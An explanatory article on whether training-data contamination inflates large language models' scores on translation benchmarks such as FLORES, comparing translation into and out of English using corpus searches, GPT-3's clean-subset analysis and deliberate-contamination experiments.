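# Training-data contamination in translation benchmarks: translating from English versus into English

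## What does it mean to test translation into and out of English?

Researchers compare machine translation systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of sentences that already have human translations. Until a few years ago, most of the systems tested were programs that only translated. Many are now large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous collections of public text. That text may include material from the benchmarks. The presence of test material in a model's training data is called contamination, and it casts doubt on the model's score because a high score could reflect memorization rather than skill at translating.

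The effect of contamination on a translation test depends on the direction of translation. Many benchmarks start from English sentences on public websites, which translators then put into other languages. If a model's training data included those websites, the model was trained on the English sentences, which are the text to translate in an English-to-German test and the expected answer in a German-to-English test.

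Some researchers therefore test only one direction. In *ChatGPT MT*, Robinson, Ogayo and colleagues (2023) measured how well ChatGPT translates from English into 203 other languages, using FLORES-200, a benchmark that contains the same sentences in about 200 languages. They left out translation into English because, they wrote, the English text came from Wikipedia and OpenAI's models had probably trained on those exact sentences, which made a fair test infeasible. *CULTIVAR* (Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) still lists the public availability of the English originals among the main weaknesses of massively multilingual benchmarks.

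### What a model reads before the test

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for every possible next token in a text (a token is a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, a program goes through the training text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable there. It does this for trillions of tokens. A model has "read" a page only in the sense that this procedure ran over the page's text. The model keeps no copy of the page, but a passage that appears often enough can become so probable that the model reproduces it word for word. Researchers call this memorisation.

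Much of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that archives public web pages. Its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the whole collection has more than 300 billion pages, and wikipedia.org is one of its most frequent domains. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that developers filter the crawl and then add curated sources, including books, code and encyclopedic text such as Wikipedia. A Wikipedia sentence can therefore enter the training data through either the crawl or the curated sources.

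Outsiders can rarely check whether it did, because few developers publish their training data. Olmo 3 is an exception. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens, with 76.1% from Common Crawl pages and 0.04%, or 2.5 billion tokens, from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. A test set of 1,000 sentences, at thirty tokens a sentence, would make up about one part in 200 million of that mix. So even when the test sentences are certainly in the data, the model may not be able to reproduce them.

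### Source, reference and score

Each item in a translation test has a source, which is the sentence to translate, and a reference, which is the human version against which a program scores the model's output. Here is an invented example, an English sentence from a website and the German version that a translator made of it for a benchmark:

- The bridge remained closed to traffic for two days after the storm.
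- Die Brücke blieb nach dem Sturm zwei Tage lang gesperrt.

One sentence pair provides two tests. In the test out of English (English→X, here English→German), the model receives the English sentence, and the scorer compares its output with the German one. In the test into English (X→English), the model receives the German sentence, and the scorer compares its output with the English one. The term "reference" is slightly misleading in the second test, because the reference is the original text and the source is the translation. Translated German also differs slightly from text originally written in German (the traces of translation are called translationese), which is another reason scores in the two directions can differ.

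The German sentence gives less detail than the English original. *Gesperrt* can mean "closed to traffic" by itself, so the translator left out "to traffic". Anyone translating the German back into English can't know that those two words were in the original.

### BLEU, worked through

BLEU, which dates from 2002, remains a standard score. It measures how many word sequences an output shares with the reference. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, precision is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as the reference contains it. Otherwise, an output that only repeated "the" would have perfect single-word precision whenever the reference contained that word. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four precisions.

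Precision by itself favours very short outputs, which have few chances to be wrong. A brevity penalty (BP) corrects for this. If the output has c words and the reference has r, then BP = e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller than r, and 1 otherwise. On a scale from 0 to 100:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Suppose one model translates the German sentence as the English original, word for word, and another translates it as "The bridge stayed shut for two days after the storm." The counts below exclude the full stop.

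| | Verbatim original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 12 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| Two-word sequences | 11 of 11 | 6 of 9 |
| Three-word sequences | 10 of 10 | 4 of 8 |
| Four-word sequences | 9 of 9 | 3 of 7 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.82 |
| BLEU | 100 | 48 |

For the paraphrase, the geometric mean of the precisions is about 0.58, and the penalty for using ten words where the reference has twelve lowers it to 0.48. The paraphrase is a perfectly good translation of the German, but it loses 52 points for wording that differs from the reference, partly for leaving out "to traffic", which isn't in the German.

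Word order can lower the score even more. "After the storm the bridge stayed shut for two days" uses the same ten words as the paraphrase, but it shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so p₄ is zero and so is the whole product. In practice, researchers reduce this effect with smoothing, a small allowance for empty counts, and they usually pool the counts over the entire test set before calculating the precisions. A BLEU of zero for a whole test is therefore rare. A BLEU near 100 is also rare unless the model is reproducing memorized references. Good translations vary in wording, so they score far below what a model could score from memory.

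### Other scores

Papers on FLORES often use two metrics related to BLEU, spBLEU and chrF. spBLEU applies BLEU's formula to word pieces from one fixed tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so it works for languages that put no spaces between words. chrF compares sequences of characters, normally up to six, and measures both how much of the output matches the reference and how much of the reference the output covers. Paraphrasing, or putting a different ending on the right word, lowers chrF less than BLEU. *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (2025) reports that paraphrasing cut BLEU to slightly less than half its original value, while chrF fell much less.

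Scores from different metrics are not directly comparable, and neither are scores from different languages. In a follow-up test by Robinson and colleagues, ChatGPT's translations from English scored 55.4 spBLEU and 71.3 chrF in French, compared with 13.8 and 35.3 in Tamil. A raw gap between scores into and out of English is also hard to interpret, because the reference translations are in different languages.

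Learned metrics are designed to avoid relying on shared wording at all. COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020, *COMET*) uses a multilingual language model to turn the source, the output and the reference into three lists of numbers that represent their meaning. In its basic version, a small network trained on human judgements uses the products and differences of these lists to predict the score a human judge would give. Google's MetricX takes a similar approach. The training data for the version in Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, include ratings in which each minor error generally counts 1 and each major error 5, so a lower score is better.

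An example input from Juraska and colleagues shows why a metric that learns from human judges can be useful. The British reference has "a draught from a grave", and the output is the same ten-word sentence with the spelling "draft". By the formula above, that one word lowers BLEU to 66 because it breaks four of the seven four-word sequences. A human judge would hardly mind the difference, and the learned metric can treat it as minor.

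The older scores are still useful. Robinson and colleagues left out COMET because it does not support many of the smaller languages. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) reported on the 2025 round of WMT, the field's annual competition, in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. They were surprised to find that chrF and two other untrained baselines agreed better with human ratings of individual segments than trained metrics that had recently been strong. Large language models acting as judges did best at ranking whole systems.

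Using the two families of metric together can help detect memorisation. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat 80 BLEU with a COMET score of 0.9 as a sign of contamination, and 40 BLEU with the same COMET score as good translation that is probably not memorised. These are rules of thumb, and they could presumably fail on a set of short, formulaic sentences. But they fit the bridge example, where recitation scores 100 and a sound paraphrase scores 48, though a meaning-based metric should rate the two about the same.

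### What exactly has the model trained on?

A test item consists of a source sentence and a reference translation, and training data can contain either one without the other. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish three forms of contamination. In source-only exposure, the training data contain the sentences the model will have to translate. In target-only exposure, they contain the reference translations. In paired exposure, they contain both, shown together as translations of each other. Kocyigit and colleagues wrote each pair as a single training example, with the name of the language in front of each sentence. They also tested a variant in which the training data contained both as separate texts, with nothing to mark them as translations. This could easily happen on the web if the English sentence is on one page and the German on another.

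Whether a page counts as source or target depends on the test that comes later. With the bridge sentence and its German version, the possibilities are these:

| The model trained on | Test out of English (English→German) | Test into English (German→English) |
|---|---|---|
| The English sentence alone | Source-only: it has seen the question | Target-only: it has seen the answer |
| The German sentence alone | Target-only: it has seen the answer | Source-only: it has seen the question |
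| Both, shown as translations | Paired: it has seen question and answer together | Paired: it has seen question and answer together |

Robinson and colleagues considered only the case where a model has seen the English sentences. Testing only translation out of English makes sense in that case, because having seen the English doesn't give the model any of the German words that the scorer will count. But a benchmark's translations are often online too, and a model that trained on them has also seen the answers for translation out of English, so testing only in that direction doesn't protect against contamination.

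An English page could raise a German→English score because a model writes its translation one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on both the source and the words already written. If pretraining has made the bridge sentence very familiar, then after "The bridge remained closed" the words "to traffic" become more probable, for a reason unrelated to the German. The model is then completing a familiar sentence instead of translating. But nothing on the English page connects that sentence with *Die Brücke blieb nach dem Sturm*, so the model must first reach the familiar opening by translating. If its translation begins "After the storm", its familiarity with the sentence may have no effect.

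FLORES is multiway parallel, meaning that every sentence exists in every language, so the same English sentence is the expected answer for some 200 source languages. If a model has memorised a web page containing that sentence, this could affect its results in all of those tests.

### The inference and its steps

The case against into-English scores assumes that a crawler collected the English text, that a developer trained a model on it, and that the model memorized it well enough to reproduce it when prompted with a translation. If so, the model's into-English scores are too high.

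Inflation is the part of a score that comes from contamination and would disappear on unseen text of equal difficulty. The definition specifies unseen text because benchmark sentences are good training material, and training on them may make a model slightly better at translation in general. Kocyigit and colleagues allowed for this by checking whether a contaminated model also improved on a test set it had not been trained on.

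Each step of the inference can fail even if the others hold. For example, the benchmark text may be absent from the training data. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) describes a search for FLORES sentences in one multilingual training collection whose compilers had tried to keep the benchmark out. The search found none for 72% of the languages.

Benchmark text may also be in the training data but have little effect on scores. Chen and colleagues replaced the people, places and institutions in 200 FLORES sentences with local ones, then had 32 models translate both versions into English. A model that had been reproducing the originals from memory should do much worse on the altered sentences. Two models' scores fell by more than 8 BLEU points, but most models' scores changed by no more than 2 points in either direction.

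Finally, a model may have trained on the text without gaining anything from it in the test. Kocyigit and colleagues deliberately added test items to the pretraining data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Training on source and translation together raised BLEU by as much as 30 points. Training on only one side had small and inconsistent effects, and a crawled English page can provide only one side.

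## Where does the benchmark's English text come from, and is it in the training data?

The case against into-English scores starts from the claim that the model trained on the benchmark's English text. This is more likely if the text came from websites that developers collect more thoroughly than others. This section examines FLORES because it led Robinson and colleagues to give up on testing translation into English.

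### How Facebook built FLORES-101

Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) built FLORES-101 to test translation in languages with little training data, few of which had a good test set. As Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021) explain in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, they wanted every sentence in every language, so that researchers could test pairs such as Xhosa and Zulu directly. With 101 languages, there are 10,100 directions of translation. Writing a separate test for each pair was not feasible, because most pairs have too few professional translators who read both languages. Several of the smaller languages also had few Wikipedia articles with well-structured sentences to start from, so the team took all its sentences from English sites.

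Ten members of the lab chose the sentences. They drew an article at random, then picked consecutive sentences by hand, usually three to five, avoiding very short or malformed ones. They used one paragraph per article, taking about a third of the paragraphs from the beginning of an article, a third from the middle and a third from the end. This gave them 3,001 sentences from 842 articles, averaging 21 words per sentence. They released the web address of each article with the sentences.

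The sentences are consecutive and unedited, so a single crawled page can expose three or four test items. A model trained on that page also received them in their original order, although most evaluators present them one at a time.

Translation companies translated the sentences into the other languages, and a program screened the results, checking, for example, that each translation was in the right language and wasn't a copy of the English. The biggest problem was translators submitting the output of an online translation engine, which the guidelines forbade. Keeping that output would have given the engine an unfair advantage in the test. A second company then rated the quality, and poor translations went back to the first. Even so, a team that later corrected the Hausa version found evidence that it had started out as Google Translate output, according to *Findings of the WMT 2024 Shared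 Task* (Burchell, Maillard and colleagues, 2024).

Goyal and colleagues divided the sentences into three splits: dev with 997 sentences, devtest with 1,012 and test with 992. Researchers normally adjust a system on a dev split and measure it on a test split. The splits draw on 281, 281 and 280 articles, which add up to 842, so no article contributes to more than one. Facebook published dev and devtest with all their translations but kept the test split private. In practice, devtest has become the test set. *GlotLID* (2023), a language identification study, used it that way "following prior work", and Robinson and colleagues used it for their main experiments.

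The benchmark has since gained languages but no new sentences. FLORES-200, released in 2022, has 204 versions in 196 languages, some of which appear in more than one script. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) puts the number of possible translation directions at over 40,000. A group of volunteers, the Open Language Data Initiative, now maintains the two public splits under the name FLORES+ and invites speakers of other languages to add to them. Contributors in 2024 added Erzya, Tuvan and Emakhuwa, among others. *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task* (Dale, Burchell and colleagues, 2025) describes the next round, which added Southern Uzbek and two varieties of Ladin, a language of northern Italy. WMT (2026) announced a further round in February.

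Contributors also revise old translations. In 2025 one team changed two thirds of the sentences in Norwegian Bokmål, and another corrected 36% of those in Moroccan Tamazight. A model that memorised the old translations no longer has the exact answers for the revised sentences when it is tested on translating from English. These revisions don't help with tests into English, because the answers are still the English sentences that Goyal and colleagues picked in 2021. Each new language adds another test with the same 2,009 public answers.

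### Wikipedia or its sister sites?

In their abstract, Goyal and colleagues wrote that the sentences came from English Wikipedia. Their detailed account names three other sites, which belong to the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit organisation behind Wikipedia:

| Site | Content | Articles | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikinews | International news | 309 | 993 |
| Wikijunior, a section of Wikibooks | Non-fiction for children up to 12 | 284 | 1,006 |
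| Wikivoyage | Travel guides | 249 | 1,002 |

They seem to have used "Wikipedia" loosely, for the whole family of sites. Other researchers took the word literally. *LLaMAX* (2024) describes FLORES-101 as "derived from English Wikipedia", and Robinson and colleagues describe FLORES-200 the same way. Burchell and colleagues, who help maintain FLORES+, name the three sites correctly.

The difference matters because developers often get Wikipedia from a dump, a file Wikimedia publishes with the complete text of one of its projects. The English Wikipedia dump contains no Wikivoyage guides or Wikinews reports. Developers have to fetch those separately, which takes more work. *Wikimedia data for AI* (2024) lists a ready-made dataset of Wikipedia articles on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. For Wikibooks and Wikivoyage, it lists dumps but no ready-made dataset. So a model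 can be trained on every article in English Wikipedia without being trained on any of the pages that FLORES came from.

Open training corpora vary in which wikis they list as sources. *Common Corpus* (2025) names Wikipedia and Wikisource, a library of older texts, among its web sources, but none of the three FLORES sites. The open dataset in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) includes "wikis published by WikiMedia", with Wikipedia and Wiktionary as examples, and a large archive of wikis from elsewhere. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) also combines Wikimedia wikis with others. These broader descriptions probably cover Wikinews, Wikibooks and Wikivoyage, though that is an inference from the wording.

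Olmo 3's encyclopedic training text includes Wikibooks as well as Wikipedia, so it could contain the one third of FLORES sentences that came from Wikijunior. The other two thirds could be in the training data only through the web crawl.

A filter that removes only Wikipedia would let through Wikinews and Wikivoyage, two sources of FLORES text, because they have their own web addresses. So although *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) describes OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, as leaving out the Wikipedia website, a model trained on it could still have seen FLORES text.

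Most pretraining corpora start from a general web crawl, according to *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), and such a crawl can include all three sites. The sites' licences also allow others to republish their text, so a sentence from a travel guide may be on several websites. A particular sentence may still be missing from the data, because crawlers miss pages and developers filter out much of the crawled text. There is therefore a good chance, but not near certainty, that the data includes any given sentence from the pages FLORES came from. A developer could be nearly certain of having any given Wikipedia sentence by using a complete Wikipedia dump.

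### The argument for leaving out translation into English

Robinson and colleagues wanted to find out which languages ChatGPT could translate well enough to be useful to their speakers. They sent it the 1,012 devtest sentences, once with only an instruction and once with five example translations in the prompt. For a smaller comparison of prompts in 12 languages, they used the 997 dev sentences. They compared the results with Google Translate's, which covered 115 of the 203 languages, and with those of NLLB, a dedicated translation model from Meta, which covered 201. They tested GPT-4 in only 20 languages because it cost twenty times as much as ChatGPT. NLLB scored higher than ChatGPT in 84.1% of the languages both models covered.

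All these results are for translation out of English, because Robinson and colleagues assumed that OpenAI's models had probably trained on the English sentences as part of Wikipedia. The sentences are not from Wikipedia. The models may still have trained on them through a web crawl, but that is less certain than it would be for Wikipedia text.

A common way to protect a benchmark is to keep part of it private, as Facebook did with the FLORES test split. Enis and Hopkins (2024), who tested Claude 3 Opus in *From LLM to NMT*, pointed out that this may not work for language models, because the English half of the private split was already public when the sentences were chosen. Withholding the split hides which 992 sentences are in it, so nobody can train on them deliberately, but a developer who trains on the whole website they came from would still include them.

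Enis and Hopkins also gave Wikipedia as the source and added that the model had "almost certainly" trained on it. As with Robinson and colleagues, correcting the source makes the claim less certain but doesn't refute it. The concern applies only to tests into English, because Facebook has never published the private split's translations. The split therefore protects tests out of English quite well but hardly protects tests into English.

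### Original pages and copied files

FLORES text can reach a model in two ways. The first is through the original web pages, which contain the English sentences but not the benchmark's translations. These pages predate FLORES-101, so a model could have trained on them even if its developers collected all their data before the benchmark's release.

The English text can also get into training data through copies of the benchmark itself, which contain the translations as well. Since Facebook released the files, other people have put them on other sites. *FLORES-200* (2022), a download page on a Faroese website, offers the sentences in 204 languages. Each language has its own file, with the sentences in the same order, so only their position shows which sentences are translations of each other. A model trained on these files would see the sentences and their translations as separate texts, while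 a copy with the languages side by side would show them in pairs. Tan and colleagues studied BLOOMZ, a model that trained on the translations too.

FLORES text also appears in other datasets. FLEURS, for example, consists of recordings of people reading FLORES sentences aloud. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) describes researchers' attempt to use FLEURS as an independent test for speech recognition models trained on another collection. They found that this collection had taken clips from FLEURS for 7 of the 11 languages the two shared. They identified the copied clips by their lengths, which matched FLEURS recordings of the same sentences to within 0.02 seconds. In Tajik, 181 of the 200 test clips contained a sentence that was also in the training clips. Searching the collection for files with "FLORES" in the name might not have revealed this overlap.

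A FLORES sentence found in training data in Samoan must come from some copy of the benchmark, because the original pages are in English. An English match could come from either the original page or a copy of the benchmark. The surrounding text would normally show which, because the original page has the sentence in the middle of an article, while in a benchmark file the subject changes abruptly every few sentences. But researchers who search training data usually report only how many matches they found.

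Developers can therefore keep every copy of the benchmark out of their training data and still train on its English sentences. To remove those, they would have to search the data for each sentence.

### What searches of training data have found

Kocyigit and colleagues did the most informative search for the English text, because they needed clean test sets before they could contaminate models on purpose. Of the 325 billion tokens in their training data, about 195 billion were English text from Dolma, an open corpus, and the rest were mostly web text in eight other languages. The test sets they checked included FLORES in Wolof, Yoruba, and Acehnese (in Arabic script).

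They searched the training data for any sequence of eight tokens from a test sentence and extended each match in both directions for as long as the two texts agreed. If the longest match covered more than 70% of the tokens in either the source or the reference, they counted the example as contaminated and removed it. For a FLORES sentence of average length, 70% is roughly fifteen words.

They removed 900 FLORES examples, about 30%, and kept 2,136. The total of 3,036 is three times the 1,012 examples in the devtest split, so they evidently started with that split in each of the three languages. From their WMT 2023 test set, they removed 681 of 10,172 examples, or about 7%.

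Kocyigit and colleagues did not report which side of the FLORES examples matched. It was almost certainly the English side, though this is an inference. They deliberately included no text in Wolof, Yoruba or Acehnese, and they noted that most contaminated examples in their test sets matched on one side only. The three versions of FLORES share the same English sentences, so each English match would count three times, and the 900 examples would represent about 300 of the 1,012 English sentences.

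The true figure for their data may be higher, because they did not normalise the text before searching. A different kind of quotation mark in the middle of a sentence could split a match in two and bring it below 70%. Accidental matches, on the other hand, raise the figure. Some of the examples that matched on both sides were stock phrases such as "For more information see our Privacy Policy", which could be on any website. FLORES sentences are mostly too long and specific to match by accident.

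A larger model's training data would probably contain more of the sentences. The 325 billion tokens were a sample from about 2 trillion, or roughly one token in six. If the researchers sampled the English text at about that rate, and each FLORES sentence was on exactly one page of the full collection, the sample should have contained at most about 16% of the sentences. It contained 30%, so many of them were probably in the full collection more than once, and the share that appeared there at least once was probably well above 30%.

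*Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, by contrast, found no FLORES text for most languages. The researchers searched a multilingual training collection for the first ten tokens of each FLORES sentence in 208 languages. Only Samoan stood out, with 7,155 matches. FLORES has only about 2,000 public sentences per language, so each Samoan sentence appeared more than three times on average. Presumably the collection's compilers left out the official files but picked up several copies from the web.

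English was among the languages without significant contamination in that collection. The 30% that Kocyigit and colleagues found is consistent with this, because the two teams searched different data. Contamination with the English text therefore depends on the corpus, and the pages being public doesn't guarantee it.

A more recent search, in *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?* (2026), also found nothing. It covered ParaCrawl, a collection of sentence pairs that a program extracted from web pages, for English with Tagalog and English with Indonesian. The researchers looked for exact matches, overlapping five-character sequences, and training sentences contained within a test sentence. The last check can catch a training sentence that matches only the first half of a long test sentence, even when the overall overlap is low. All three checks gave 0.0% for both languages.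 But ParaCrawl is a poor guide to what a general language model is trained on, because it includes an English sentence only if the program also finds what looks like its translation, and most English web pages have no translation.

No outsider can run these searches on ChatGPT's training data, so the best available comparison is Dolma, which, like most pretraining corpora, draws heavily on the public web. Judging by Kocyigit and colleagues' search, ChatGPT had probably trained on at least a few hundred of the 1,012 English sentences that Robinson and colleagues wanted to use, and possibly on most of them.

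## Does having read only the English text raise into-English scores?

OpenAI faced this question in 2020 with GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT with 175 billion parameters. Its researchers had tried to remove benchmark text from the training data, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. So they tried to work out afterwards how much the remaining text had raised the model's scores.

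### GPT-3 and its clean subsets

The researchers searched the training data for long runs of consecutive words from each test item (12 words for the German-English test) and flagged any item with at least one match. The unflagged items formed a "clean" subset. If contamination had inflated GPT-3's score on the full test, its score on the clean subset should be lower.

In the German-English test from WMT 2016, they flagged 739 of 2,999 items, or 25%. They inspected the flagged items and found no German sentences paired with their English translations. The matches were in one language only, mostly snippets about events in the news. These are the BLEU scores for all the translation tests they checked:

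| Test | Items flagged | All items | Flagged items | Clean items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German→English | 25% | 43.0 | 47.4 | 40.8 |
| English→German | 25% | 30.9 | 32.6 | 29.9 |
| Romanian→English | 21% | 41.3 | 40.4 | 41.6 |
| English→Romanian | 21% | 25.8 | 24.9 | 26.1 |
| French→English | 14% | 41.4 | 40.9 | 41.4 |
| English→French | 14% | 39.9 | 38.3 | 40.3 |

The researchers estimate the effect on the German-English test at 1 to 2 BLEU. The drop in score is about twice as large into English as out of English, as you'd expect if GPT-3 had memorized the English answers. But the Romanian and French tests don't fit this explanation, because GPT-3 did slightly worse on the flagged items than on the clean ones in both directions.

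This method can mislead if flagged and clean items differ in difficulty. A sentence that shares 12 consecutive words with a web page may contain a stock phrase or an official title, which a model can translate easily whether or not it has seen that page. OpenAI's researchers found a likely case of such a difference in PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. GPT-3 did about 3 percentage points worse on the clean items, but so did a model 25 times smaller, which had far less capacity to memorise, so the flagged items were probably just easier. If the clean items were easier instead, the method could hide some memorisation.

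The researchers had also searched their whole corpus, but GPT-3 trained on only 40% of the filtered web crawl, so it had probably never seen some of the flagged items.

### Contaminating models on purpose

A better test compares two models that differ only in whether they have trained on the test items. To set this up at Google, Kocyigit and colleagues first trained two uncontaminated models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the same 325 billion tokens. About 5% of this text was ordinary sentence pairs from WMT, which models of this size need in order to learn to translate. The team had removed every test item that its corpus search matched, so these baseline models had probably seen almost none of the remaining items.

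Training a new model from scratch for every kind of contamination would have taken too much compute, so the team continued training from checkpoints (copies of the baseline saved partway through training) and replaced a little of the ordinary text with test items. This cut the compute needed by more than half. Each contaminated model also shared its starting weights, data order and much of its training with the baseline, which reduced chance differences between them.

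The team added items from the WMT 2023 test sets to the training data in source-only, target-only or paired form. The items appeared 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through training, or at random points between 30% and 90%. Each item appeared 1, 10 or 100 times. With a few extra variants, that made 42 conditions for each model size.

Paired exposure raised scores in nearly every case. The largest gains were about 30 BLEU points for the 8B model and about 9 for the 1B model. The average gain was 2.5 times as large for the 8B model as for the 1B model, and gains grew with the number of copies. These conditions were probably close to ideal for recall, because the paired examples had exactly the same format as the test prompts and the model only had to continue a text it had already seen from the beginning.

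The effect faded as training went on. In German→English, with 100 paired copies, an early spike of about 70 BLEU shrank to about 40 after another 100,000 training steps. Items spread throughout training caused smaller peaks but inflated scores the most by the end. This case is also the most realistic, because developers normally shuffle their data.

### Inflation or real learning?

To separate real improvement from inflation, Kocyigit and colleagues also tested every model on WMT 2024, which they had not added to the training data, so any improvement there must be real. In English→German, with 100 late paired copies, the 8B model's score rose from 31.0 to 47.6 on the contaminated 2023 test, but only from 24.0 to 26.1 on the 2024 test. About 2 of the nearly 17 points therefore look like better translation and the rest like inflation. This estimate is rough because a BLEU point doesn't mean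 the same thing at different levels of quality. Averaged over the language pairs, the gains from paired exposure were up to 26 points larger on the contaminated test than on the clean one.

The gains on the two tests hardly differed on average, whether models had been trained on only the source text or only the target text. Kocyigit and colleagues concluded that one-sided contamination doesn't fundamentally distort scores, at least for models of these sizes.

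This control doesn't cover translation into English, though, because all the 2024 tests were either out of English or from Czech to Ukrainian. For into-English translation, the direction that worries evaluators, we have only the comparison with the baseline model.

### What happened to the into-English scores?

Fortunately, the appendix to the study gives those scores language by language. Here are the 8B model's BLEU scores after late exposure to the English sentences alone, with paired exposure for comparison:

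| Into English from | No exposure | English only, 1 copy | English only, 10 copies | English only, 100 copies | Paired, 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 33.6 | 33.9 | 34.7 | 35.7 | 47.6 |
| Russian | 28.4 | 27.9 | 28.1 | 28.7 | 38.1 |
| Ukrainian | 27.6 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 27.7 | 40.7 |
| Hebrew | 38.6 | 37.9 | 39.0 | 39.9 | 59.9 |
| Chinese | 19.8 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 32.6 |
| Japanese | 10.4 | 10.3 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 22.9 |
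| Average change | | −0.4 | +0.1 | +0.8 | +13.9 |

With a single copy of the English text, the model scored slightly below the baseline in five of the six languages. With 100 copies, its score rose by less than a point on average, while 100 paired copies raised it by nearly 14 points.

Kocyigit and colleagues found that more copies of one side made no significant difference across all their language pairs, but the into-English scores do seem to rise a little. Models trained only on the foreign sentences are a useful comparison because they received the same number of extra texts at the same point in training. Their into-English scores were 0.4 points below the baseline with 1 or 10 copies and 0.6 below with 100. Models trained only on the English did no better than these with 1 copy, about 0.4 points better with 10, and about 1.4 points better with 100, where they were ahead in all six languages.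 Having read the answers therefore probably does raise scores, but it took 100 copies to produce a modest gain.

Scores on MetricX, a learned metric on which lower is better, barely changed. With 100 copies of the English text alone, the average for the six languages improved by 0.03, compared with about 2.2 for paired exposure. The model may have picked up some of the reference's wording without translating any better, though differences this small could also be noise.

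Training on only the target-language text raised scores more for translation out of English. When the 8B model had trained on the German, Czech or other translations alone, its scores out of English rose by an average of 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5 points for 1, 10 and 100 copies. Some of that gain may be real learning. Translating into German, the model gained 2.2 points on the contaminated test and nothing on the 2024 test, which suggests inflation, but into Russian it gained more on the 2024 test than on the contaminated one.

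Exposure to whole sentence pairs also inflated scores more out of English than into English, most clearly in percentage terms, because scores out of English start lower. In absolute terms, the difference depends on the language. With 100 late copies, German, Russian and Ukrainian gained more out of English, while Hebrew and Japanese gained more into English. An evaluator who drops the into-English tests therefore keeps the direction in which this exposure inflates scores by a larger percentage.

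### Can a model connect the two sides by itself?

In the variant with separate source and target texts, Kocyigit and colleagues added one copy of each late in training. Scores rose more than with the target alone, but less than with marked pairs. The gain was larger when both texts were in the same batch (the group of texts the model processes before each adjustment of its weights) than in different ones. The 8B model also gained more from the added source texts than the 1B model did. So a model can apparently link a sentence to its translation even when they aren't marked as a pair, and larger models may be better at it. Tan and colleagues found that in BLOOMZ, which was trained on marked pairs, the effects of contamination carry over to other translation directions.

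The link fails if the model doesn't know the other language. Kocyigit and colleagues ran into-English tests on the Wolof, Yoruba and Acehnese versions of FLORES, none of which they had deliberately included in the training data. Even after 100 paired copies, the 8B model's scores were close to zero:

| Into English from | No exposure | Paired, 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Acehnese | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Yoruba | 1.4 | 1.3 |
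| Wolof | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The model had trained on each of these English answers 100 times, right next to the Wolof sentence, and still couldn't produce them. It had learned plenty of English but not how to translate the Wolof sentence into it.

### How far does the experiment reach?

These results are strong evidence against the simple form of the worry, that a model's into-English score is worthless if the model has read the English page. The 8B model showed no sign of a benefit until it had read far more than a few copies of the English text.

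Still, this is one experiment, and the team's budget allowed only one set of starting weights and one ordering of the data. Scores for individual languages also fluctuated between checkpoints, so a change of half a point in one language means very little. The contaminated text came from WMT rather than from the pages behind FLORES, except in the three languages that the models couldn't translate at all. The team also inserted each English sentence as a separate text, while on a real page it sits in the middle of an article.

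The most serious limit is model size, since 8 billion parameters is small by current standards. Kocyigit and colleagues caution that the growth they saw between 1B and 8B may not continue in larger models. The answer for a much larger model depends on how much more it memorises and whether a foreign sentence can make it recall what it has memorised.

### How memorisation grows

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested the GPT-Neo family of models, which range from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They gave each model the beginning of a passage from its training data and counted the passage as memorised if the model wrote the next 50 tokens exactly. Each tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages memorised. Their sample deliberately included many passages that were repeated often in the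 training data, so the increase would be smaller for ordinary text.

To test whether the larger models were just better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different data. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and common phrases, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of what GPT-Neo reproduced was therefore memorised.

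Repetition has a similar effect. Models seldom reproduced a passage they had seen only a few times, but the chance rose steadily with more copies. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a 1B model needed about 64 exposures before it could recite much text word for word, and 3B and 8B models needed fewer. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) compares several more recent model families, including Olmo, and reports that memorisation rises almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. But the rate differs a lot between families, and a more capable model doesn't necessarily memorise a larger share of its data.

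However, developers also train larger models on more text, which reduces memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages between 0 and 256 times into the training data of 1B and 8B models. The 8B models needed fewer copies to memorise a passage. But for the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than one trained on 100 billion. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them.

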